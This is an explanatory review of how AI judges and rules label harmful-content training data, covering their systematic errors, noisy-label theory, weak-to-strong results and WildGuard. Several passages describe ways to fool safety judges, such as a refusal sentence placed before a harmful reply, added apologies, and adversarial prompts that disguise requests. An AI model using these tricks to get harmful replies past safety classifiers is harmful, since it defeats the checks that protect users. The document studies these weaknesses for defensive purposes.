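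The three prompted judges were small open models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so the wording may account for some of the misses. The classifier also had an advantage because the test set came from the same project that built it. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found a similar one-sided error in other prompted models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which tended to label compliance with a harmful request as evasion. It cites earlier work in which models of about the same size matched GPT-4 as safety judges after fine-tuning, so size alone does not explain the misses.

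*Safety-Flag* (2026) tested four specialised classifiers, and all four had a lower average false-alarm rate than the 33% average for general-purpose models. However, they could miss more of the harms that their written policies left out. ShieldGemma's policy, for example, covers only four types of harm, and the classifier missed most of the harmful items in a dataset with a wider range. If a developer used such a classifier to label a student model's training data, those harms would be labelled as safe throughout.

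### Errors that follow the wording

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested whether wording alone could change a verdict by pairing each reply with a copy that began with an apology. The apology did not remove anything harmful, so the right answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always called the apologetic copy safer, choosing it 97 percentage points more often than the original. For GPT-4o the difference was 83 points. Command R favored the original by 49 points, and its larger version, Command R Plus, was almost neutral.

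The effect was smaller in more realistic comparisons between replies from two different models, where adding apologies to one model's replies changed how often it won by at most 15 percentage points. The order of the two replies could matter more, with a shift of up to 29 points for one judge.

The judges' agreement with human annotators ranged from 62% to 71%, and those with higher agreement were not reliably better at ignoring apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that models often apologise when they refuse an unsafe request. If most of the safe replies in a test set contain an apology, a judge can match the human labels by reacting to the apology, so high agreement on that test set doesn't establish that the judge recognises safety.

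Judges that label one reply at a time can also miss harm because of a reply's style. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing the style of the replies in a dataset added up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful replies that a judge missed. Gao found that putting a refusal sentence before a harmful reply reversed between 39% and 88% of the prompted judges' correct "harmful" verdicts, but only 0.4% of the HarmBench classifier's.

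Lin and colleagues' judge flagged real refusals because of the harmless text that followed. Gao's prompted judges made the opposite mistake on similar-looking replies, passing harmful text because a refusal came before it. Student classifiers trained on labels from these two sources could learn opposite errors about replies that begin with "I can't help with that".

Some judges also seem to rely on offensive vocabulary. In one example from *Safety-Flag*, a general-purpose model failed to flag a statement, free of slurs and swear words, that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. In another, a model flagged a harmless remark that someone had made about themselves.

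The judges in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may be harder to mislead with an apology. A more recent paper, *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when given a context or definition of safety that conflicted with their existing assumptions. This is a problem for developers with unusual policies. If a medical service allows detailed discussion of drug doses, for example, a judge that keeps applying a stricter standard would mislabel such replies every time.

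### Errors that follow the type of case

An overall error rate can hide a category that the judge almost never gets right. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a human rater and a language model each sorted the same 105 replies by how the replying model had handled the request.

| Human's label | Replies | Judge gave the same label |
|---|---|---|
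| Compliance | 38 | 35 |
| Refusal | 21 | 18 |
| Clarification | 15 | 14 |
| Safe help | 27 | 5 |
| Source isolation | 4 | 0 |

The judge matched the rater on 69% of the replies. They usually agreed on plain compliance, refusals and requests for clarification, but 22 of their 33 disagreements were on replies that the rater had labelled as safe help. Because there was only one rater, some of these disagreements may reflect an unusual reading of the category. Whoever was right, a student model trained on the judge's labels would have few examples of what this rater called safe help.

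Error rates can also depend on who is speaking. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial service that detects harmful messages. The service missed 4.9% of messages from perpetrators, but 36.4% of messages in which a bystander reported ongoing harm. A classifier trained on the service's labels would learn to overlook many bystander reports.

Asking a second judge does not necessarily expose a systematic error. In *Before You Continue* (2026), a study of whether chatbots recognise urgent safety problems, automated judges agreed with one another on 96.6% of 986 labels, with a kappa of 0.93. When one human annotator audited the study's labels, kappa was only 0.53, though this lower figure also reflects the annotator's own errors.

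Panels of judges help most when the judges' biases differ. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took a majority vote of three models, chosen partly because some of their biases ran in opposite directions. This panel was much less sensitive to wording and the order of the replies than most single judges, but order and apologies still affected it.

### False alarms when failures are rare

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, runs 21 AI judges on its products' replies. Each checks for one type of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis, stating a false fact or breaking off in mid-sentence. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, ran these judges on 2,482 synthetic test cases. The judges raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 were correct, a precision of 0.6%. False alarms made up less than 8% of the roughly 52,000 individual verdicts, but real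 failures were so rare that the false alarms still far outnumbered them.

For most types of failure, the team then ran the judge several times and kept a flag only if every run raised it. It also picked the most suitable model for each type and rewrote many of the instructions so that judges would flag only clear and serious failures. After these changes, the number of flags fell to 88, of which 43 were correct, so precision rose to 48.9%. False alarms were still about half of all flags, though they made up fewer than one in 1,000 verdicts.

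Repeated runs remove random errors, because a random false alarm is unlikely to recur every time, but the team had to find the causes of systematic errors. For example, the flattery judge's instructions included a keyword-style rule to flag three or more phrases of praise close together, so it flagged warm feedback even when the feedback also contained specific corrections. Because the team changed several things at once, its results do not show how much each change contributed.

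The two precision figures are not strictly comparable. The team checked the original flags with a mix of fixed rules and human review, but people checked all 88 later flags. The team also chose the new settings using the same test cases, which probably makes the later result look better than it should. The number of real failures rose from 24 to 43, so either the old judges had missed at least 19 or the first check had wrongly dismissed some. The new judges caught all 570 severe failures that the team had written or generated as a safeguard, but those were deliberately obvious, so they are little guide to how well the judges handle borderline cases.

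False alarms also seem to have been common outside the synthetic test. Over six months, the judges reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model failed to confirm 94% of these reports. Some of the unconfirmed reports may have been correct, since the second model could also make mistakes.

A judge's errors can change suddenly, too. When a vendor upgraded the model behind one of MagicSchool's judges, the share of replies that the judge passed as factually accurate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Rohlfs and colleagues traced the drop to the judge rather than the replies. A developer who collected training labels before and after such an upgrade would be treating two very different label sources as one.

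Content moderation has the same problem. *SITO* calculates that if 1% of messages were harmful, only 18% to 36% of the commercial service's flags in three categories, including bullying, would be correct. The estimate is based on few false alarms, so the true figure for any particular platform could be quite different.

### Where judges do as well as people

In some tests, AI judges agree with human annotators as well as the annotators agree with one another. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared the two groups on a balanced sample of 80 examples, each rated for severity from 1 to 5. For the models' final replies, the judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.82 with the human scores, while the correlation between human annotators was 0.78. For the reasoning before the replies, the figures were 0.80 and 0.74. When the scores were reduced to "safe" or "unsafe", kappa between judges and humans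 was 0.74 for replies and 0.71 for reasoning.

Mishra and colleagues' larger audit of Gemini gave a similar result. In these settings, a developer who could afford only one ordinary annotator might lose little by using the judge instead. But a judge that matches the average rate of human agreement can still make systematic errors. For example, two people might disagree on scattered difficult cases, while the judge disagrees with both of them on one particular kind of reply.

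*APEX-Harm* (2026), a test of AI agents in shared workspaces, reports even higher agreement. A human annotator, working without seeing the judges' answers first, agreed with one judge on 38 of 40 cases and with another on all 20. These samples are too small to be conclusive, since even a perfect score on 20 cases is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 83%.

Some questions may be easier for a judge to answer than others. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest replacing a general question about safety with a specific one, such as whether a reply contains misinformation, but they did not test this.

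Human labels can contain the same systematic errors as an AI judge's labels. Gao had two people independently label 80 harmful replies that the AI judges had mislabelled. They disagreed on five, and a closer look showed that all five were harmful. In two of those cases, a polite refusal at the start of the reply had misled one annotator, as it had misled the judges.

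## When is a classifier more accurate than the labels it was trained on?

Nothing in the training data marks which labels are wrong, so a classifier can correct a mistake only if the labels on similar cases point to the right answer. This depends largely on whether the label source's mistakes are random or systematic.

### Random mistakes average out

Suppose 1,000 training replies give much the same instructions for burgling a house, and a careless labeller randomly marks 700 of them harmful and 300 harmless. A classifier that cannot tell these replies apart has to give them all the same label. It matches the most training labels by marking them all "harmful", so it gets every reply right even though 30% of those labels were wrong.

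Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved a general version of this. They assume that each label flips independently with a fixed probability. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that a case $x$ is truly harmful, and $\tilde\eta(x)$ the probability that its training label is "harmful". If harmful and harmless cases have the same flip rate $\rho$, then

$$\tilde\eta(x) - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2\rho)\left(\eta(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

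As long as $\rho$ is below one half, both differences have the same sign, so the more common label is still the right one. The noise only shrinks the majority, so the student needs more examples to find it.

On a standard two-dimensional test problem called "banana", a classifier trained on correct labels reached 90.8% accuracy. With 40% of the training labels flipped at random, it still reached 88.5%, which was 28.5 percentage points higher than the 60% accuracy of the labels it learned from.

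Wrong labels reduce accuracy more when the dataset is small. On 270 heart-disease records, one method that Natarajan and colleagues tested scored 83% with a fifth of the labels flipped, but only 57% with two fifths flipped. Always choosing the more common class would have scored about 56%.

Random errors can also be more common in one direction than the other. For example, a labeller might miss 40% of harmful replies at random but never raise a false alarm. A borderline reply with a 70% chance of being harmful then has only a 42% chance of being labelled "harmful", so an ordinary student would classify it as safe. Lowering the student's threshold from 50% to 30% corrects this, as does giving the "harmful" labels more weight in training. Natarajan and colleagues show that such a correction exists whenever the labeller's miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to less than one.

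Some of an AI judge's errors are random. A classifier trained on enough of the judge's labels could average out much of the variation that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found when they repeated their test.

### Rules and judges repeat their mistakes

Most of the errors in the previous section were systematic. A rule gives some texts the wrong label every time and, as Lang and colleagues point out, no random process corrupts its labels.

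If the 1,000 burglary guides all opened with an apology, and the judge marked 700 of them harmless for that reason, the most common label would be wrong. A student that treats the guides as alike would mark all 1,000 harmless, so its error rate on them would be 100%, compared with the judge's 70%.

Judges with the same overall error rate can therefore produce very different students. In each row of this table, the judge is wrong on 10% of all replies. The student has plenty of data and can recognise each type of reply, but it cannot distinguish between replies of the same type.

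| Where the judge's mistakes fall | Judge's error rate | Student's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| On 10% of the replies of every type | 10% | 0% |
| On 40% of one type, which makes up 25% of replies | 10% | 0% |
| On 80% of one type, which makes up 12.5% of replies | 10% | 12.5% |

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, turn this idea into a theorem. They measure how much the noisy labels reveal about the right answer for each case, and call this the relative signal strength. With two labels it is

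$$M(x) = \max\left\{\frac{\tilde\eta(x) - \frac{1}{2}}{\eta(x) - \frac{1}{2}},\ 0\right\}.$$

The signal strength is zero wherever the more common label is wrong. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of cases on which the signal is zero or very weak. Ordinary training, which ignores the noise, adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the lowest achievable error rate, plus a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows. With two labels, no training method can guarantee an added error below $\varepsilon/2$, however much data it has, because in the worst case the student can only guess on the cases without a signal. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) similarly finds a lower limit on the error, proportional to the amount of noise.

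If a rule always labels the same input the same way, every mistake it makes is a case with no signal, so $\varepsilon$ equals the rule's error rate. The theorem then guarantees only that a well-trained student will be at most slightly worse than the rule, and gives no reason to expect it to be better.

In practice, students are sometimes more accurate than their labels, so something else must be helping them. *Label Noise* suggests what this might be. Its best experimental results, on a collection of images with mistaken human labels, came from a very simple classifier that used features another model had learned without labels. Using these features limited the mistakes the classifier could copy.

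### Why some mistakes are hard to copy

Lang and colleagues explain how such a restriction can help, using the rule that labels a film review by whether "incredible" or "horrible" occurs more often. One reviewer called watching the film an "incredible burden", so the rule labels the review positive. If the reviewer had written "horrible burden", the rule would have labelled it negative.

A student that counts words can match both labels, including the wrong one. Lang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a pretrained model's sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. A linear classifier can only separate these embeddings with a single flat boundary. The two reviews have similar embeddings, so the student will usually give them the same label. If most reviews like these are labelled correctly, the student fits the training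 data best by calling both negative, which corrects the rule's mistake.

Their theorem rests on three definitions:

- The **neighbourhood** of a text $x$, written $N(x)$, is the set of texts that count as close to it, such as its paraphrases.
- A student is **robust** at $x$ if it gives every text in $N(x)$ the same label as $x$. A more general version of the theorem allows a small share of exceptions.
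- **Expansion** describes how closely the rule's correct labels surround its mistakes.

To define expansion exactly, take the reviews of one true class, say the negative ones, that the rule has labelled. Let $G$ be those it labelled correctly and $B$ those it labelled wrongly. Now let $U$ be a part of $G$ on which some possible student is both right and robust. The data have expansion $c$ if, whenever $U$ makes up more than a minimum share $q$ of $G$,

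$$P(N(U) \mid B) > c \cdot P(U \mid G).$$

For example, suppose $c$ is 0.8 and the student is right and robust on 90% of the correctly labelled reviews. The neighbours of those reviews then include more than 72% of the mislabelled ones. The student gives these neighbours the same label because it is robust, and that label is correct because all the reviews belong to the same true class. The student therefore corrects more than 72% of the rule's mistakes, although its training data didn't mark which labels were wrong.

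The theorem turns this argument into a limit on the student's error rate. Within one true class, let $a$ be the rule's error rate, $d$ the share of cases on which the student disagrees with the rule, $e$ the student's error rate and $u$ the share of cases at which the student is not robust. Then

$$e \le d + a\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2a}{1 - 2a}\,u.$$

This is Theorem 4.1 in the paper. It requires the rule to be right on more than half of the class and the minimum share $q$ to be below $\frac{3}{4}(1 - 2a)$. The student must also fit the rule's labels fairly well, so the share of cases on which it disagrees with the rule or is not robust can be at most $(1 - a + 3ca)/4$.

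Without an assumption about neighbours, the student's error rate can be as high as $a + d$. Expansion lowers that limit by $\frac{3}{2}ca$ for a student that is robust everywhere. By the earlier identity $e = a + d - 2r$, such a student must correct enough of the rule's mistakes that $r$ is at least $\frac{3}{4}ca$. The theorem guarantees that the student is more accurate than the rule if the two disagree on a fraction of cases smaller than $\frac{3}{2}ca$.

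The theorem also suggests that an AI judge's mistakes may be harder to correct than a keyword rule's. Changing one word can change a keyword rule's label, so many of its mistakes have correctly labelled paraphrases. A judge that responds to meaning will more often give a reply and its paraphrases the same label, which is usually what developers want. If it always did so, no mislabelled reply would have a correctly labelled paraphrase, $c$ would be zero, and the limit would return to $a + d$. The student might still correct some mistakes through another kind of similarity, since the theorem allows any definition of a neighbourhood.

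### The film reviews worked through

To test the theorem, Lang and colleagues measured expansion on real reviews. They used a language model to paraphrase each review without the words "incredible" and "horrible", then had GPT-4 add whichever word would make the rule's label correct. They trained the student five times on different parts of the data and looked for the set of reviews with the lowest expansion.

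The first five rows of this table come from their measurements, and the last two follow from the error identity. Each percentage is out of the reviews in that class that the rule labelled.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rule's error rate ($a$) | 11% | 33% |
| Student's disagreement with the rule ($d$) | 12% | 29% |
| Measured expansion ($c$) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Calculated limit on the student's error rate | 5% | 37% |
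| Student's error rate ($e$) | 4% | 35% |
| Rule's mistakes that the student corrected ($r$) | 9.5% | 13.5% |
| New mistakes by the student ($d - r$) | 2.5% | 15.5% |

On negative reviews, the student corrected most of the rule's mistakes and made few new ones. On positive reviews, it corrected the rule's mistakes on a larger share of all reviews, but it made slightly more new mistakes than corrections. The calculated limits predicted this difference. The limit for negative reviews was below the rule's error rate, which indicated that the student would be more accurate than the rule, while the limit for positive reviews was above the rule's error rate.

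The split between corrections and new mistakes is approximate, because the student's highest disagreement and highest error rate may come from different runs. The averages are slightly more favorable to the student on positive reviews, where it was right on 69.1% and the rule on 67.1%. But the student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points between runs, so the two-point gain could easily be chance. On negative reviews, its average error rate was 4.5%, which is inconsistent with a highest rate of 4%, but both figures are far below the rule's 11%.

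The limits in the table come from a tighter version of the theorem in the paper's appendix:

$$e \le \frac{d - a(2c' - 1) + 2c'a\,u}{1 - 2c'a}, \qquad c' = \frac{c}{1 - a + ca}.$$

The simpler formula would have given a limit of 9% instead of 5% for negative reviews, and the same 37% for positive reviews. Lang and colleagues left out the term for reviews where the student is not robust, and their search could have missed a set with lower expansion, so their limits are estimates. The limits were still close to the student's real error rates.

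A similar argument explains coverage expansion. If a robust student is wrong about an unlabelled review, it is also wrong about that review's neighbours. Some of those neighbours have correct labels, so the mistake would worsen the student's fit to its training data. The rule labelled 6% of the reviews, but the student trained on those labels was right on 81.8% of all test reviews. The same type of classifier reached 89.4% when trained on correct labels for the full training set. The word-counting student classified every unlabelled review as negative, so it was right on 50.1% of all test reviews.

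A developer still needs correct labels to use the theorem, because calculating the limit requires the rule's error rate in each true class. Lang and colleagues also used a classifier trained on correct labels to check that each paraphrase had kept its original sentiment.

### Identical training data, opposite results

Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that even a better analysis of the labels could not, in general, show whether a student is more accurate than its source. They study students that predict a number, such as a harm score, and measure each student's average squared error. The students are linear, so each can represent only some of the patterns in the data.

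Suppose the source's score is the correct score $f$ plus an error $e$. In the simplest case they study, the student learns the parts of $f$ and $e$ that it can represent and drops the others. Writing "in" for the part that the student can represent and "out" for the part that it cannot, the average squared errors are

$$\text{source: } \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2, \qquad \text{student: } \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|f_{\text{out}}\|^2.$$

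The student is more accurate than its source exactly when the error it drops is larger than the part of the correct score it drops. In one of the paper's examples, the sources have an average squared error of 5 in both cases, but the student's error is 3 when it cannot represent the sources' largest mistake and 6 when it can.

Another example shows why the labels alone cannot settle the matter. Let $u$, $z$ and $v$ be three features of a text, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$ like independent coin tosses. The source gives the score $2u + z + v$. The student can use only $u$ and $z$, so it learns $2u + z$. Now compare two possible correct scores:

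| | Correct score is $\frac{1}{2}u + v$ | Correct score is $-\frac{1}{2}u - v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Source's average squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's average squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Better of the two | Source | Student |

Dropping $v$ makes the student less accurate if the correct score contains $v$, but more accurate if the correct score contains $-v$, because $v$ was then part of the source's mistake. The training labels, the student and its disagreement with the source are the same in both cases. Li and Cai show that any method without access to correct scores must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases, however many unlabelled texts it examines.

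The paper's formulas may not apply to a fully fine-tuned language model, which is not linear, and its experiments use only artificial data. The impossibility result depends less on these details, because it needs only two situations that produce the same data. The earlier tables of students with equal agreement but different error rates showed the same problem for yes-or-no labels.

Li and Cai mainly study how to choose among several sources, and accuracy can be a poor guide here too. A judge with large mistakes that the student cannot represent may be a better teacher than a more accurate judge whose mistakes the student can easily learn. In one simulation, the correlation between a source's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. They do not establish how often this happens with real judges.

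### Correct labels for choosing the settings

Developers also use labels to decide how to train the student. They usually try several settings, such as the learning rate and the length of training, and keep the version that scores best on validation examples. In many studies of learning from rules, those examples had correct labels.

Zhu and colleagues, in the same 2023 paper that defined the student's relative gain, tested how much this mattered. They used eight English datasets. Four involved sorting texts by topic, sentiment or type of question, two involved relations between things mentioned in a sentence, and two involved finding names. Most of the training labels came from simple rules. All the students started from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and the researchers compared five training methods:

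- ordinary fine-tuning on the rules' labels
- giving less weight to training examples that seem unhelpful
- using a second model to correct the labels
- two forms of self-training, in which the student learns partly from its own predictions

They chose the settings in three ways, and ran each experiment five times:

| How they chose the settings | Result compared with the rules' labels |
|---|---|
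| Best score on correctly labelled validation examples | All five methods did better |
| Best score on validation examples labelled by the rules | Barely any improvement |
| At random, without validation examples | About the same as choosing by the rules' labels |

Two of the five methods need validation examples during training, so the random settings applied only to the other three.

How the students change during training helps explain these results. RoBERTa had already been trained on about 100 billion words before it was given the rules' labels. Early in training on those labels, its predictions matched the correct labels better than they matched the rules' labels, even though it was learning only from the rules. With more training, it began to copy the rules' mistakes. A developer who stops training at the right moment gets a student that is better than the rules, but needs correct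 labels to know when that is. If the rules also label the validation examples, a later version that has copied more of their mistakes will score higher.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with versions of RoBERTa pretrained on only 1 million or 10 million words. These students learned the rules' labels faster than the correct ones and struggled to beat the rules at any point. The ability to correct labels therefore seems to come largely from pretraining.

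The film-review student corrected the rule without this help. Lang and colleagues used the rule's own labels to decide when to stop training, and they did not tune the other settings. The results probably differ because their student could adjust only a linear classifier on top of fixed embeddings, while Zhu and colleagues' students could change the whole language model and so had far more freedom to fit the rules' mistakes.

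A handful of correct labels per class was often enough to choose settings that let the students beat the rules, and the benefit usually levelled off at about 30 per class. But those examples were often more useful as training data. With fewer than five per class, one of the best methods for learning from rules still did better than training directly on the correct examples alone. With ten per class, direct training did better on three of the four text-sorting tasks. Finding names took more examples. On one of the two datasets, direct training needed 400 correctly labelled sentences to do better, which was still only 0.3% of the number the rules had labelled.

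The researchers also trained models first on the rules' labels and then on the correct ones. Ordinary fine-tuning followed by this second step did as well as the more complicated methods. With 50 correct examples per class, or 500 correctly labelled sentences for tasks that involve finding names, the rules' labels added less than one percentage point on six of the eight datasets.

Correctly labelled examples helped most when their labels matched the rules' labels about half the time, and results fell sharply when they matched more than 70% of the time. A developer with a small budget for human labelling could therefore look for cases the judge is likely to get wrong, since a random sample would contain few of them if the judge is accurate.

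The task may be harder for harmful content than these results suggest. Ten examples can show what a sports article looks like, but ten harmful replies cannot cover fraud, weapons, self-harm and everything else a safety policy forbids. Zhu and colleagues also did not test labels from AI judges, whose mistakes may be harder to correct than those of simple rules.

### Weak teachers and strong students

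A student model can outperform its teacher, an observation that Lang and colleagues trace back to at least 2006. It drew much more attention after Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* in 2023. They studied whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, using a small model teaching a larger one as a stand-in.

They first trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. Then they trained a larger model on those labels, and compared it with an identical model trained on correct ones. Their main measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

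$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{teacher}}.$$

A student that only matches its teacher scores 0%, and one that does as well as if all its labels had been correct scores 100%. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard language tasks, GPT-4 taught by a model at the level of GPT-2 | Typically about half |
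| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% with some larger ones |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10% |

On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues raised the share to nearly 80% by changing the training objective to favour confident predictions, even when these contradicted the teacher. The same change did not solve the problem on every kind of task. The students recovered least when predicting people's preferences, which is probably the closest of the three to judging whether a chatbot's reply is safe.

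Much of a strong student's advantage can come from abilities it had before training. A newer study allows a comparison, because it also tested the students before they learned from the teacher. In Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, small language models taught larger ones to answer multiple-choice questions, solve mathematical problems and find the best move in chess puzzles. These are two of the results on multiple-choice questions:

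| | OLMo2-13B taught by OLMo2-1B | Qwen3-14B taught by Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's accuracy | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |
| Gap recovered, by the 2023 formula | 83% | 97% |
| Share of the possible improvement from training | 12% | 87% |

The OLMo student was already 30.7 points more accurate than its teacher before training on any labels, and training on the teacher's labels added less than one point. The Qwen student improved by 6.6 points, most of the gain that correct labels would have given it. Both students look like successes by the 2023 formula, but a classifier can be more accurate than its label source without having learned much from that source's labels. To find out how much the labels helped, a developer also has to test the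 same model before training.

Safety developers usually do the opposite and use a large judge to label data for a smaller, cheaper student. The student has less prior knowledge with which to correct the judge's mistakes, and Zhu and colleagues' results with less pretrained models suggest that it would be more likely to copy them. It could still average out random errors, and it might not learn some systematic ones because they are hard for it to represent. But the successes of strong students with weak teachers are a poor guide to how often a smaller student would avoid its judge's errors.

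### Keeping only the labels that are likely to be right

A developer can also try to remove the teacher's mistakes before training, instead of relying on the student to correct them. Uzunoğlu and colleagues built a filter, a small neural network that uses the teacher's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) to estimate whether each of its labels is correct. The filter is trained on examples whose correct labels are known, then scores the teacher's labels on new data. The student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

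The next table shows what share of the possible improvement from training the students achieved, for different pairs of teachers and students. In every comparison, the filtered and unfiltered sets had the same number of examples.

| Task | Teacher–student pairs | Unfiltered labels | Filtered labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 8 | 12% to 91% | 93% to 114% |
| Mathematical problems | 4 | 73% to 85% | 89% to 93% |
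| Chess puzzles | 8 | 70% to 96% | 76% to 111% |

Simpler filters helped less than the trained one. For the OLMo student that had gained almost nothing from unfiltered labels, keeping the answers to which the teacher gave the highest probability raised the share from 12% to 18%. Keeping those on which two teachers agreed raised it to 39%, and the trained filter raised it to 96%. Both simpler filters can keep wrong answers, because a teacher can be confident in a mistake and two teachers can make the same one.

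Some students did better with filtered labels than with the same number of correct ones. The largest Qwen student solved 44.1% of the chess puzzles after training on filtered labels, compared with 39.9% after training on the answers in the puzzle database. When the researchers kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the database's answers, the student still solved 43.6%. Most of the advantage therefore came from which puzzles the filter selected. The filter tended to select easier puzzles, but training on a random selection of equally easy ones did not help the larger students.

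The database's answers were not always the best ones either. The researchers used a strong chess program to check moves that the filter had kept although the database marked them as wrong, and many were better than the database's answer. Scoring a student against that database would count these better moves as mistakes.

The filter still needs correct labels, but they can come from another dataset. For the multiple-choice and mathematical tasks, a filter trained on one dataset worked on others with the same format. It became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not test it on safety labels. To use it with an AI judge, a developer would need the judge's internal activations, which companies that sell access to their models generally do not provide.

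## Do harmful-content classifiers beat their label sources on human labels?

To find out whether a student classifier has learned more than its label source, researchers have to score both on the same human-labelled cases, using the source exactly as it was when it labelled the training data. A different model or different instructions would make different mistakes. Papers on harmful content rarely do this. Most compare a new classifier only with older ones, which doesn't show whether it improved on its labels. One paper comes close to the full test, and two more run it with part of the label source changed.

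### Who labelled WildGuard's training data

The closest case is WildGuard (Rao, Han and colleagues, *WILDGUARD*, 2024), which is built from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Its three tasks are to classify whether a prompt is harmful, whether a reply is harmful, and whether a reply refuses the request. The last two answers can differ. For example, a chatbot that won't explain how to kill a Python process (stop a running program) has refused, but neither the question nor the reply is harmful.

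The 86,759 training items got their labels in several ways:

| Training items | Number | Main source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic prompts with replies from open models | 35,642 | GPT-4 |
| Synthetic prompts alone | 36,237 | Whether the prompt was written to be harmful or harmless |
| Prompts from existing safety datasets | 9,491 | Those datasets |
| Difficult replies written by GPT-4, and their prompts | 3,501 | The kind of text GPT-4 had to write |
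| Real users' prompts | 1,888 | OpenAI's moderation service |

For the first group, the researchers told the open models to refuse or to comply. GPT-4 then labelled the results on all three tasks, and the researchers recategorised any item that had not turned out as intended. GPT-4 therefore labelled 94% of the 37,976 replies in the training data and wrote the other 6%. It had much less influence on the prompt labels.

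Human annotators checked 500 items that GPT-4 had labelled. Their majority vote matched GPT-4 on 92% of prompt-harm labels, 82% of response-harm labels and 95% of refusal labels. The response-harm labels therefore left the most room for correction.

### The student against GPT-4

Rao and colleagues scored WildGuard and GPT-4 on existing public test sets and on two new ones with human labels. WildGuardTest has about 1,700 prompts with replies, and three people labelled each. XSTest-Resp adds replies to XSTest, a set of prompts that includes many harmless questions with alarming words in them. These are the F1 scores:

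| Task | Test set | WildGuard | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt harm | Five public sets, average | 86.1 | 84.6 |
| Prompt harm | WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 87.9 |
| Response harm | Four public sets, average | 82.4 | 82.9 |
| Response harm | XSTest-Resp (one of the four) | 94.7 | 91.3 |
| Response harm | WildGuardTest | 75.4 | 77.3 |
| Refusal | XSTest-Resp | 92.8 | 98.1 |
| Refusal | WildGuardTest | 88.6 | 92.4 |

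(The paper gives GPT-4's average on the four public response sets as 82.0, which would put WildGuard ahead, but the four scores it lists average 82.9.)

WildGuard does better than GPT-4 on prompt harm and worse on refusal. The two are close on response harm, where WildGuard has a clear lead only on XSTest-Resp, and that lead could easily be chance. The WildGuard paper describes the set as 368 harmful replies and 78 harmless ones, but those numbers are almost certainly swapped, because annotators found only 271 replies that complied with the request at all. If 78 replies are harmful, the F1 scores imply that WildGuard made 8 mistakes on the 446 replies and GPT-4 made 13 or 14. On refusal, the same arithmetic gives WildGuard about 25 mistakes and GPT-4 only 7, a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance.

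WildGuard also had some preparation for XSTest-Resp, because Rao and colleagues generated harmless training prompts to fit XSTest's ten categories of misleading question and used the same categories for most of the difficult replies. WildGuard may have done well on these questions because it was trained on similar ones, whereas GPT-4 had only its instructions. Such training is useful in a product, but it makes the result weak evidence that WildGuard corrected GPT-4's labels.

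### Better labels or better learning?

On WildGuardTest, WildGuard beats GPT-4 at detecting harmful prompts only because it does better on adversarial prompts, which disguise a request to get it past a safety system. WildGuard scored 85.5 on these and GPT-4 scored 81.6. On plain requests, GPT-4 scored higher, with 93.4 to WildGuard's 91.7.

The way the researchers made the adversarial prompts may explain WildGuard's lead over GPT-4. They generated plain prompts to be harmful or harmless, then rewrote them using tricks collected from real users. A judge may miss a request for a bomb recipe hidden in a story, but whoever hid the request knows it is there. Any of WildGuard's training labels that came from the original prompts could therefore be more accurate than GPT-4's labels for the disguised versions.

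The paper's ablations, in which the researchers retrained the classifier without one part of its data, fit this explanation. Without the synthetic adversarial data, WildGuard's score on adversarial prompts fell from 85.5 to 77.1, below GPT-4's. Without the prompts from existing safety datasets, it fell only to 84.5, so human-written data cannot account for much of the lead. Those prompts mattered more for response harm on the public sets, where removing them lowered the average from 82.4 to 76.4. A direct test of label correction would require retraining WildGuard on GPT-4's labels alone, which none of the ablations did.

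WildGuard scored 70.8 on ToxicChat, a human-labelled set of real prompts to a chatbot, while OpenAI's moderation service, one of its label sources, scored 25.4. This is weak evidence that a classifier can learn more than its label source, because the service supplied only about 2% of WildGuard's labels. Removing the 1,888 prompts that the service had labelled still lowered WildGuard's ToxicChat score by 10.3 points. They were the only training prompts taken from logs of real conversations, which may have mattered more than the quality of their labels.

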